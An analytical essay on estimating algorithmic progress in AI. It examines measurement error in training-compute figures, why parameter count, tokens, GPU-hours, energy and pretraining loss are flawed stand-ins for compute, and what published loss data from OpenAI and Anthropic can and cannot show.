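Multiple imputation usually assumes that figures are missing at random. Fan (2026), in *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation*, recommends either it or maximum likelihood for such data. For compute, the gain over dropping incomplete models can be small. If only the date and score are known, the imputation just reproduces the relation found in the complete models. It adds information when other details are known, such as the parameter count or the number of chips. The earlier advice not to impute compute from scores alone therefore still holds, even though the random draws remove one fault of doing so.

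### Modelling the errors

Imputation treats a figure as either known or missing, but most compute estimates are somewhere in between. An error model gives each one its own uncertainty. The researcher writes down an equation for the scores, another for the spread of true compute around its trend, and a third for how recorded figures differ from true ones, then fits all three together. The effect is to pull each recorded figure towards the trend:

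$$\text{expected true } x = \text{trend} + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_{e}^2}\,(\text{recorded } x - \text{trend})$$

Suppose a model's recorded compute is ten times the trend for its date. The expected logarithm of its true compute corresponds to 7.7 times the trend if the figure is labeled "Confident", but only 2.7 times if it is labeled "Speculative". Using these expected values in the regression gives uncertain figures less influence and removes the attenuation.

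This correction works only if the researcher assumes the right size for the errors. In the main example, the correct assumption of 0.4 turns the coefficient of 8 back into 10 and gives the true rate of 3.2 times a year. Assuming 0.2 gives 5.1 times a year, and assuming 0.6 gives 1.4. Epoch AI's labels can make a compute figure look less certain than it is, so a researcher who took them literally would probably overcorrect and underestimate the rate of algorithmic progress.

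A researcher who doesn't trust any particular figure for the error can calculate bounds instead. The ordinary regression gives a coefficient on compute that is too low. To get one that is too high, the researcher makes recorded compute the outcome, uses the score to help explain it, and inverts the slope. In the main example, with other factors varying by 6 points, the two coefficients are 8 and 15.6, and the true b of 10 lies between them. The implied rates of algorithmic progress range from 1.25 to 6 times a year.

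These bounds are wide. *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* explains that the ratio of the lower to the upper bound equals R², the share of variation that the regression explains. If the regression includes other variables, the ratio equals the share of the remaining variation explained after removing their effects, which is 0.51 here. An R² of 0.3, typical of comparisons between people or firms, makes the upper bound more than three times the lower one. The bounds can also be wrong if the measurement errors depend on true compute or on performance.

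Pratt and Krasker (1986), in *Bounding the Effects of Proxy Variables on Regression Coefficients*, avoid those assumptions by requiring only a minimum correlation between the proxy and the true variable. They derive intervals that hold whatever the true variable's other correlations are, but the minimum correlation has to be very high for the intervals to be of much use. Over the ten-year sample described above, recorded compute could drift from true compute by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year and still have a correlation with it of more than 0.99. With b correctly estimated, that drift alone could put measured progress anywhere from 2.3 to 4.4 times a year.

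### Testing the method, and data missing not at random

The most direct way to learn about the errors is to test the estimation method on models with known compute. A researcher hides the published figures, estimates them from the same kinds of clues available for closed models, and compares the two. To check the three conditions for a good proxy, the researcher needs to know how much the errors vary among models of the same date, whether they show a trend over the years, and whether they are related to how well a model performs for its compute. The average error matters least, because being off by the same factor for every model doesn't affect measured progress.

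A method that works for Llama 3.1 may not work for GPT-6 Astra. If compute data is missing not at random, models with known compute don't represent the rest. Ordinary multiple imputation then draws from the wrong distribution, and adding more draws doesn't correct this. Dropping the models with missing compute can be safer than imputing it if disclosure depends only on compute and date.

An error model can include an additional equation for the probability that a developer publishes a model's training compute, given its true value. In principle, this can correct the bias from selective publication. But the equation has to cover figures that nobody outside the company has seen, so the result depends largely on the form assumed for the equation.

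Sensitivity tests remain useful because they don't require the researcher to know why the figures are missing. Suppose a study compares models released two years apart, and half of the later ones have imputed compute. With b held at 10, the study estimates g at 5 points a year, which means algorithmic progress of 3.2 times a year. The researcher then repeats the calculation with different imputed figures. If those models really used a quarter of the imputed compute, average compute in the later year was 0.3 orders of magnitude lower, so g rises by 1.5 points a year and algorithmic progress rises to 4.5 times a year. If they used four times the imputed compute, algorithmic progress falls to 2.2 times a year. It would disappear if they had used 100 times the imputed compute.

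A range of 2.2 to 4.5 is more believable than a precise 3.2, and outside facts can narrow it. For example, Anthropic's ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models rules out some of the higher values. With b fixed, an upper limit on recent models' compute puts a lower limit on algorithmic progress. Such limits hold whatever the reason for the secrecy. Exact figures for even a few closed models would be more useful, because they would show how far off the imputed values are for the developers that matter most. Data on more open models can't show this, however many are added.

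## How well does parameter count stand in for training compute?

Researchers who lack compute figures usually use parameter count instead, mainly because they can get it for more models (64% of those in Epoch AI's database, compared with 38% for compute). If a developer doesn't publish the count, an outsider can often calculate it from a description of the architecture.

The largest model in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), a study of a new training method, is a convenient example. It has 24 layers and represents each token as a list of 1,536 numbers. Each layer has four attention matrices of 1,536 × 1,536 and three other matrices of 1,536 × 4,096. An input table and an output table each hold 1,536 numbers for every one of 32,000 possible tokens. Adding these up gives:

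$$24 \times (4 \times 1{,}536^2 + 3 \times 1{,}536 \times 4{,}096) + 2 \times 32{,}000 \times 1{,}536 \approx 778\ \text{million}$$

The paper reports 777,862,656 parameters, and the formula counts all but about 81,000 of them. The formula doesn't depend on how long the model trained, so the parameter count is easy to get but is of limited use for estimating compute.

By 2021, researchers had gathered the parameter counts of 139 systems, partly to try to separate algorithmic progress from growth in model size. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) analysed 238 notable models and found that sizes grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year before 2018 and by 0.9 a year afterwards. Earlier work had put the speedup in training compute at around 2015, so using model size to date it would give an answer about three years late. Villalobos and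 colleagues suggest that the gap reflects growing interest in language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the developers that no longer disclose parameter counts for several of the most resource-intensive systems. Reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, though this may only reflect which developers still report them. A researcher who took the flat trend at face value would conclude that training compute had stopped growing and would attribute all further gains to better methods.

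### When size is enough

With r training tokens per parameter, a language model's training compute is about 6rN², so:

$$\log_{10} C = \log_{10}(6r) + 2\log_{10} N$$

When r is the same for every model, the first term is a constant and log N carries the same information as log C. A model ten times as large used 100 times the compute, so the researcher can halve the coefficient on log N to get the coefficient on log C.

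Parameter count can also stand in for compute when r varies, as long as every developer sets r by the same rule. The 2020 scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Under this rule, a tenfold difference in size means about 22 times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for their 2022 paper and reached a different rule. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) summarises it as roughly doubling the tokens when the parameters double, so a tenfold difference in size means about 100 times the compute. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

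Before that paper, most developers of large language models followed neither rule. They trained on roughly 300 billion tokens regardless of model size, so a model with ten times the parameters used only ten times the compute. A sample that spans these years mixes several relationships between parameter count and compute, so no single conversion is right for all of it.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and used about the same training compute. Anyone who inferred compute from size by assuming a constant ratio of tokens to parameters would conclude that Chinchilla had used a sixteenth of Gopher's compute. Choosing a better ratio counts as algorithmic progress, but the size of the gain is unrelated to that factor of 16.

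Later work has mostly supported a fixed optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters, but estimates of that ratio differ. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) refitted the original data with three different ways of counting parameters and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found 10 to 12 on other datasets, with no clear trend as compute increased. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 pointed to about 40. For a model of a given size, training on 40 tokens per parameter takes four times as much compute as training on 10.

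In 2022 it was reasonable to expect developers to settle near one of these values. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that a better understanding of scaling laws had already led researchers to use a nearly fixed ratio of model size to data.

### How far the ratio has moved

That ratio did not last, because many developers now train smaller models for much longer to make them cheaper to run. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* gives medians from 257 base models whose reports state both parameters and tokens:

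| Type of model | Median tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Dense, under 1 billion parameters | 6,800 |
| Dense, 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| Dense, 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1,640 (active parameters only) |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight language models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, reaching about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

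GPT-3 and Llama 3 8B are near opposite extremes in training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so 6ND gives about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. It has 22 times fewer parameters than GPT-3 but used 2.3 times as much compute. If we assumed the same number of tokens per parameter for both models, we would estimate that Llama 3 8B used almost 480 times less compute than GPT-3, an error of more than a factor of 1,000.

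Models with the same parameter count can differ greatly in training compute. Meta trained Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 70B, released nine months later, on 15 trillion, so Llama 3 70B used about 7.5 times as much compute. A regression that controls only for size would attribute the whole improvement in performance to the passage of time.

### What the drift does to measured progress

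The running example, with b = 10, g = 5 and true algorithmic progress of 3.2 times a year, shows how large this error can get. Suppose that tokens per parameter triple every year, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. A researcher who doesn't know this calculates compute from size, using the ratio from the first year, r₀:

$$\hat{x} = \log_{10}(6r_0) + 2\log_{10} N$$

True compute is higher than this by a factor of three after one year and nine after two. On the logarithmic scale, the gap grows by log₁₀(3), or 0.48, a year. Substituting x = x̂ + 0.48t into the equation for scores gives:

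$$\text{score} = a + 10\,(\hat{x} + 0.48\,t) + 5\,t = a + 10\,\hat{x} + 9.8\,t$$

The time slope is 9.8 instead of 5, so algorithmic progress appears to be 10^0.98, or about 9.5, times a year. This is the true rate of 3.2 multiplied by the yearly growth in tokens per parameter. Any steady change in that ratio multiplies the measured rate in the same way. If the ratio doubled each year, measured progress would be 6.3 times a year.

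This result assumes that the ratio is the same for all models released at the same time, that every model is dense, and that performance depends only on total compute, not on how a developer splits it between size and data. The last assumption slightly overstates the proxy's error. Training a small model far beyond the best ratio improves it less than the same compute could have improved a larger model, so the real inflation would be somewhat below a factor of three.

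The assumption about models released at the same time matters more. Developers often train every size in a family on the same data. Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B, for example, were both trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the larger one used ten times the compute, while the constant-ratio formula implies 100 times. If all models released at the same time were trained on the same amount of data, the coefficient on compute would fall from 10 to 5, and the error would be much greater. The table compares the two cases, assuming that tokens per parameter triple each year on average and compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year.

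| How the researcher uses size | Same tokens per parameter within a year | Same number of tokens within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at a constant ratio | 9.5 times a year | 126 times a year |
| Compute at the correct average ratio for each year | 3.2 times a year | 42 times a year |
| Savings in parameters instead of compute | 3.1 times a year | 11 times a year |

Real samples are probably closer to the right-hand column. In the medians above, models about ten times larger have five to seven times fewer tokens per parameter. If all the models used the same dataset, they would have ten times fewer. This comparison is only a rough guide because the medians combine models from different years. The researcher therefore needs to know how the ratio changes with model size, as well as its average for each year. At that point, they might as well look up the training tokens and use 6ND.

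The number of training tokens per parameter varies a lot, even among large models. In Epoch AI's table, the ten dense models from 2024 range from 26 tokens per parameter for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B to 554 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 orders of magnitude. In the previous section's main example, random errors of that size raised measured progress to 6x per year. The errors from using parameter count in place of compute are systematic, because the largest models tend to have the fewest tokens per parameter.

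The bottom row of the table makes no claim about compute, and some studies measure progress this way. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match it, divided by the number it has. Among open base models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is roughly 12-fold growth a year. Training tokens don't appear in this ratio, so a developer can raise density by training a model of the same size on more text.

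In the right-hand column, the number of parameters needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of 11 a year. Better methods account for only a factor of 3.2, and extra training data accounts for the other factor of 3.5. The example matches the published rate so closely by coincidence, but it shows that density can grow rapidly even when algorithmic progress, in the sense used here, is much slower. The paper also notes that the growth rate it reports depends on the benchmarks and reference models.

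On a test of factual knowledge, newer models did little better than older ones of the same size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measured how many facts 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 could recall. Parameter count alone explained 82% of the variation in accuracy. At equal size, accuracy rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which was indistinguishable from zero, while the densing law predicted 1.3 points.

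The likely reason is that a model needs parameters to store facts, and more training can't make up for having too few parameters. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) similarly found that memorisation kept improving as tokens per parameter fell, while reasoning was best at around 20 tokens per parameter. Parameter count is therefore a sensible control for a test of recall, because size itself limits performance. Its success there is little evidence of how well it represents compute on a test of mathematics or coding.

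### Parameters that do different amounts of work

For a mixture-of-experts model, a researcher has to choose between the total parameter count and the number active per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them per token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With active parameters, 6ND gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A researcher who knew only the model's size and assumed 20 tokens per parameter would get 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the total count, which is 16 times too high, or 1.6 × 10²³ from the active count, which is 20 times too low. For Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters with 32 billion active, the same estimates are 40 times too high and 24 times too low.

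DeepSeek-V3 trained on 22 tokens per *total* parameter and Kimi K2 on 15.5, which a researcher could easily mistake for a sign that the Chinchilla ratio of roughly 20 still holds. As developers switch from dense models to mixtures of experts, total counts increasingly overstate the compute used by new models, which makes algorithmic progress look too slow. Using active counts at a fixed ratio understates compute and makes progress look too fast.

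Active parameters are an incomplete guide to performance, even when the number of training tokens is known. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* found that reasoning ability depended on both active and total parameters. Among models trained on the same number of tokens per total parameter, those that used more experts per token did better.

Embeddings cause a smaller version of the same problem. Villalobos and colleagues had to treat a 2014 version of Word2Vec as an outlier. It had around 10 billion parameters, nearly all in word embeddings, when other language systems were far smaller. In the smallest model in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, the input and output embedding tables hold 55% of the 60 million parameters. Counting them makes the model 2.2 times as large and, at a constant ratio of training data to parameters, its estimated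 compute 4.8 times as high. In the 778-million-parameter model, counting them raises the estimate by only 31%.

Other designs do more computation per parameter. Looped models pass each token through the same layers several times, which multiplies the compute but not the parameters. The latent feedback method feeds a model's final internal state for one token into its processing of the next. This takes 20–27% more training compute per token but barely changes the parameter count. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) showed that the ranking of two models can reverse depending on whether researchers compare parameters or FLOP.

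Parameter count is an even less reliable guide to training compute when comparing models from different fields. Image models reuse each weight many times, and game-playing systems also generate their own training data, often by searching through many possible moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero had fewer parameters than the image classifier AlexNet but took almost 100,000 times as much compute to train.

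There is no common version of r to correct for this. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts images for vision models, words for language models and timesteps for games, and states that systems are directly comparable only within a field. A study that covers several fields therefore needs a separate conversion for each. Otherwise, a shift in the sample from games to language will look like a surge in compute. Villalobos and colleagues found very few models with between 20 and 70 billion parameters, but the corresponding gap in training compute was small and appeared only among language models.

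Before most of these models existed, Merity, Keskar and Socher (2018), in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*, called parameter count a generally poor proxy for a model's complexity and hardware requirements. They made exceptions for models meant for small embedded devices and for models so large that the count alone shows they need substantial resources.

In their own experiments, a model with 151 million parameters trained in 12 hours on one NVIDIA Volta chip, while another with 47 million took 47 hours on the same type of chip. About 107 million of the larger model's parameters were in its table of 267,735 words, and the smaller model processed three times as many tokens. The smaller model was also an LSTM, which has to process text one step at a time and leaves much of the chip idle. Idle time lengthens training but doesn't add operations, so that part of the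 objection doesn't apply to compute measured in FLOP.

### Predicting emissions from size

Environmental researchers face the same gaps, and one team has tested a parameter-only estimate on models for which it had better data. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, estimated the carbon emissions from training 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They used reported energy, hardware or FLOP where possible. For models with only a parameter count, they fell back on a regression, which predicts emissions rather than compute:

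$$\text{emissions} \propto N^{1.45} \times (\text{carbon intensity of electricity})^{0.34}$$

The regression also adjusts for whether the model is instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow instructions. The exponent on N has a standard error of 0.054, so the average relation between size and emissions is estimated quite precisely. Wang and colleagues give no R² for this regression. In a separate regression, emissions rose with FLOP to the power of 0.83. Dividing the exponent on N by 0.83 suggests that compute rises with about the 1.75th power of size. This is between the power of 1 expected if all models were trained on the same number of tokens and the power of 2 expected if the ratio of tokens to parameters were fixed. The two regressions use different models and controls, so the 1.75 figure is approximate.

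A precise average relation can still predict individual models badly. Wang and colleagues measured these errors by taking models with good data, hiding some of it and estimating the emissions again. Relative error here is the difference between the new estimate and the original figure, divided by the original figure.

| Information kept | Models | Median relative error | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
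| Training FLOP | 312 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Parameter count, no FLOP | 123 | 0.99 | 1.92 |

Wang and colleagues consider the parameter-based estimates informative to within an order of magnitude. But their median error of 0.99 is very poor, because guessing zero emissions for every model would give an error of exactly 1. The measure is somewhat harsh, since an estimate of twice the true value counts as the same error as a guess of zero. Some of the error also comes from unknown hardware and electricity, but that affects the FLOP-based estimates too, which are much more accurate.

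Errors this large are tolerable in *Hugging Carbon* because its main aim is to estimate total emissions. The models with the least available information make up about half of the repositories but only 7% of the estimated emissions. A regression that estimates algorithmic progress normally gives every model the same weight, so small, poorly documented models would have far more influence on the result.

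Pachot and Petit (2026), in *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts*, rejected the parameter-only approach for training as "too brittle", though they didn't test it. Their method, which they apply to 41 current models, also uses training tokens, architecture, hardware and the type of training. When a model has no public token estimate, they assume 20 tokens per parameter. The token count for those models then depends only on parameter count, so the method keeps much of the brittleness they criticized. The assumed ratio is also about a tenth of the current median for dense models with 10 to 100 billion parameters, and 1/340 of the median for those with less than a billion.

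## Which other model-level measures can stand in for training compute?

Developers publish other details related to compute, including the number of training tokens, the hours their chips ran and occasionally the cost or energy. Even the most secretive ones reveal who released a model and when. The table shows what happens in the running example if a researcher uses each of these in place of compute and assumes that its relation to compute never changes. Each year in this example, compute grows 4.2-fold, tokens per parameter triple, chips become 1.41 times as fast, and true algorithmic progress is 3.2-fold.

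| Measure | Relation to training compute (C) | What changes over time | Measured algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (D) | C = 6D²/r | Tokens per parameter (r) | 1.05 times a year |
| Operations per forward pass (F) | C = 1.5rF² | Tokens per parameter (r) | 9.5 times a year |
| GPU-hours | C = GPU-hours × chip speed × utilisation | Chip speed | 4.5 times a year |
| Training cost | C = cost × FLOP per dollar | Price of computation | More than 3.2 |
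| Energy | C = energy × FLOP per joule | Efficiency of chips | More than 3.2 |
| Developer | One average level per company | Every company's compute | 13 times a year, if b is known |
| Release date | The average trend | Nothing | No estimate possible |

### Training tokens and forward passes

A researcher who knows a model's training tokens (D) but not its parameter count (N) can estimate N by dividing D by an assumed ratio of tokens to parameters (r), which turns the compute formula 6ND into 6D²/r. If the true ratio triples every year and the researcher keeps using the first year's value, estimated compute is three times too high after one year and nine times too high after two. Gains from better methods then look like gains from compute, and the time slope falls from 5 points a year to about 0.2. This error divides measured progress by three, while using parameter count in place of compute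 multiplies it by three.

Token counts also can't distinguish between sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 7B and 70B. Open developers usually publish the size of their training data, but their models' parameter counts are available too, so compute can be estimated as 6ND without a proxy.

When both numbers are available, a researcher can also enter them separately:

$$\text{score} = a + b_N \log_{10} N + b_D \log_{10} D + g\,t + \varepsilon$$

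Estimating separate coefficients for log N and log D lets extra parameters and extra data have different effects, whereas a regression on 6ND treats them as equal. If the ratio of D to N is fixed, ten times the compute raises log N and log D by 0.5 each, so the coefficient on compute is (b_N + b_D)/2. Dividing g by that coefficient gives algorithmic progress as usual. However, the sample needs enough variation to estimate both b_N and b_D.

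The number of operations in a forward pass, F, is about twice the number of parameters active per token, plus the operations that compare tokens in attention. Using F instead of parameter count avoids some of the worst errors in estimating training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has almost ten times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B but uses about half as many per token, so its F is about half as large. The two models trained on nearly the same number of tokens, so DeepSeek-V3 also took about half the training compute.

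Researchers can calculate F for any model with a published architecture, including image models and looped models. But F, like parameter count, depends only on the model's design. Converting it to training compute still requires D, and assuming a fixed ratio causes the same error.

### GPU-hours, cost and energy

GPU-hours reflect the length of training, which makes them a better measure in principle, but developers seldom report them for models whose compute is unknown. Of the 825 notable models in the data that Morand and colleagues downloaded in 2024, only 112 had both a training time and a number of chips. At least 106 of those also had a compute figure, so using GPU-hours would have filled at most six gaps. Epoch AI already converts GPU-hours to compute where it can, so another researcher could add little.

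GPU-hours grow more slowly than compute because newer chips perform more operations per hour. If chip speed rises by a factor of 1.41 a year, using GPU-hours in place of compute raises the time slope in the example from 5 to 6.5, and measured progress from 3.2 to 4.5 times a year. If the developer names the chip, multiplying each model's GPU-hours by the chip's peak speed removes most of this error, but it doesn't correct for differences in utilisation.

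Training cost has the same problem, and it also depends on prices. A company that signed a large contract early may pay much less per hour than one renting the same chips at short notice. Two published costs may also cover different things, since one could include staff and failed runs. Costs are rarely published, too. An outsider can estimate one from GPU-hours and a rental price, but the estimate adds no information about compute beyond what the GPU-hours already provide.

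Energy figures can be circular in a similar way. Morand and colleagues calculated energy by assuming that every chip ran at its full rated power, which they say could overstate consumption by up to a factor of two, and added 10% for the data centre. They used reported GPU-hours for 112 models and calculated GPU-hours from Epoch AI's compute figures for another 93. A regression that replaced compute with these 93 energy figures would reuse the same compute data in a less accurate form.

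Measured energy would be more useful. But NVIDIA's workstation cards drew only slightly more power in 2023 than in 2013, while becoming much faster, so compute per unit of energy has probably risen in about the same way as compute per GPU-hour. Carbon emissions are a worse proxy because they also depend on how the electricity was generated. Morand and colleagues had to assume that each model was trained on the average electricity mix of its developer's country.

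### Developer and release date

The developer's name is nearly always available. Using it as a control gives each company its own constant, which covers both its usual amount of compute and the usual quality of its methods. But a constant can't account for growth in compute. If every company's compute rises 4.2-fold a year, the time slope is still 11.2 points, the same as with no control for compute, instead of 5.

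Companies also improve at different rates. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, breaks this down by company. OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, while Anthropic's showed no change until late 2025, when their rate also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times.

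If that is right, a regression with one shared time trend would fit neither company well, and the estimate would depend on how many models each had in the sample. The researcher could give each company its own trend, with a break where the rate changes, but most companies have too few models for that.

Release date is known for almost every model and predicts compute well, so it is useful for filling in missing compute values. But it can't be the control for compute in a regression that already uses the date to measure algorithmic progress, because the two variables would be identical.

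### Inputs and outcomes

Tokens, GPU-hours and energy are inputs to training. Their errors as measures of compute can be large, but a researcher who knows the chip, or the ratio of tokens to parameters, can correct them. Pretraining loss and capability scores are outcomes that depend on the quality of the methods as well as the amount of compute, so they are unsuitable as controls even if they are perfectly accurate.

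To see why, let m be the number of points that better methods add to a model's score:

$$\text{score} = a + b\,x + m + \varepsilon$$

Now suppose the researcher replaces x, the logarithm of compute, with an outcome q that contains a share s of the gain from methods:

$$q = x + \frac{s\,m}{b} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \text{score} = a + b\,q + (1-s)\,m + \varepsilon$$

The time slope captures only the remaining share, 1 − s. If m grows by 5 points a year and q contains half of m, the slope is 2.5 and measured progress falls from 3.2 to 1.8 times a year. If q contains all of m, q is effective compute, and algorithmic progress appears to be zero. Econometricians call a variable like q a bad control. Imputing compute from benchmark scores fails for the same reason.

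Training compute can also depend on the quality of the methods, because a developer might give a larger budget to a method that did well in small experiments, or extend a run that was going well. The resulting correlation would make b too high. This is a problem for any regression of this kind, even with exact compute figures, but it is much milder than the problem of using the result of training as a control.

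### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Two companies recently published enough data on pretraining loss to test this. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 therefore means that it gave the correct token a typical probability of about 40%.

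*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on the same held-out text from the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers compare their models by this measure and use it in shared safety standards.

The loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). It then began to fall quickly, reaching 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Cotra and Denain, at METR, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, which is the sevenfold acceleration mentioned earlier. They left out an unreleased model with an even lower loss. The size of the acceleration depends on how the trend is fitted, and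 METR gives a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Some of the change could be an artefact. OpenAI has admitted that the test set is small. It also switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which changes the loss per token even if the model predicts text equally well. Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. But the switch happened long before 2026, so it can't easily explain the recent fall.

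gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less exciting explanation than a sudden improvement in research. On this account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then rapidly scaled up several times using chips it had accumulated in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the default hypothesis and thinks METR should have discussed it. There is some support for it in public statements. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the end of a two-year research effort, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reports.

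The loss data fits either story. Suppose that ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.1 (a round number, since OpenAI hasn't published the real one). A fall of 0.156 a year is then worth 1.56 orders of magnitude of effective compute, but it could come from any of these combinations:

| Growth in pretraining compute | Algorithmic progress | Fall in loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 22 times a year | 1.7 times a year | 0.156 |
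| 4.2 times a year | 8.7 times a year | 0.156 |
| None | 36 times a year | 0.156 |

The top row assumes that methods kept improving at the pace implied by the old trend of 0.022 a year, and that compute didn't grow before 2026. Growth of 22 times a year is less implausible than it sounds, because it amounts to only a tenfold increase from February to November. A company that had missed two years of normal growth, at 4.2 times a year, would be behind by a factor of 18. So gw's explanation doesn't require an unusual amount of compute, at least under this guess about the effect of compute.

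gw's account also includes two years of ordinary research that OpenAI put to use all at once. That would be genuine algorithmic progress, but a regression on release dates would assign it to a few months of 2026 instead of the two years in which researchers did the work.

OpenAI's models show that a company can reach about the same loss in different ways. GPT-4.5 and the later GPT-5.5 have similar losses, and the blog Don't Worry About the Vase attributes GPT-4.5's loss, which was low for its time, to the model's size. The two losses alone are not enough to tell how much compute either model used.

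The solution is to regress loss on compute. Raschka says he would love to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If OpenAI also published the losses of several model sizes trained with one recipe, outsiders could estimate the effect of compute directly instead of guessing it, as was done for the table.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan responded in December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's own losses and arguing against using loss alone to limit AI development. The table combines some of the figures, as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. The two companies measure loss on different data, so only comparisons within a company are meaningful.

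| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly equal losses because OpenAI built both reasoning models on GPT-4o, as The Decoder notes. Reinforcement learning then raised only their scores. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, so loss doesn't correctly rank the models by score. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

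Controlling for loss should therefore remove the contribution of better pretraining methods, because they lower the loss, but leave the contribution of better post-training in the time slope, because it doesn't. The three Claude Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in eight months at the same loss, and a regression that controls for loss would count all of that gain as an effect of time. The gain is a reasonable measure of Anthropic's progress after pretraining, but it includes the effect of any extra compute used for reinforcement learning and leaves out progress in pretraining.

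Kaplan also argues that loss is now a much better indicator of a model's capabilities than total training compute, because algorithms have improved so much. I think this best illustrates the distinction between inputs and outcomes.

Loss predicts capability better than compute does because it also reflects improvements in pretraining methods, but a control for compute has to exclude those improvements.

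Loss has also fallen without a matching jump in measured capability. Techkoll reports that when OpenAI's loss fell suddenly in 2026, neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's showed a break. METR researchers suggested in a preliminary note that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and that improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while barely changing loss. If OpenAI's progress came mostly from that skill before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, the indices could have risen steadily throughout.

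The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. It took 14 months to fall from 0.279 to 0.250, and another seven to reach 0.225 in an unreleased model. Another unreleased model, from August, had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released later. Release dates can therefore lag behind the research by months, and the lag varies between models.

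A developer's technical choices can also change the loss without changing the compute. 机器之心 lists several from Kaplan's post, including how the developer lowers the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) near the end of training.

### Observational scaling laws

Capability scores can still help with one part of the problem, which is estimating the effect of compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models instead of training their own. They found that models' results on many benchmarks could be summarised by a few shared factors, with the first accounting for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. Within each model family, the capability factor, S, rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

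$$S = \theta_f \log_{10}(C) + \nu_f$$

The slope θ and the constant ν have a subscript f because each family has its own values. A family with better data or methods gets more capability from the same compute.

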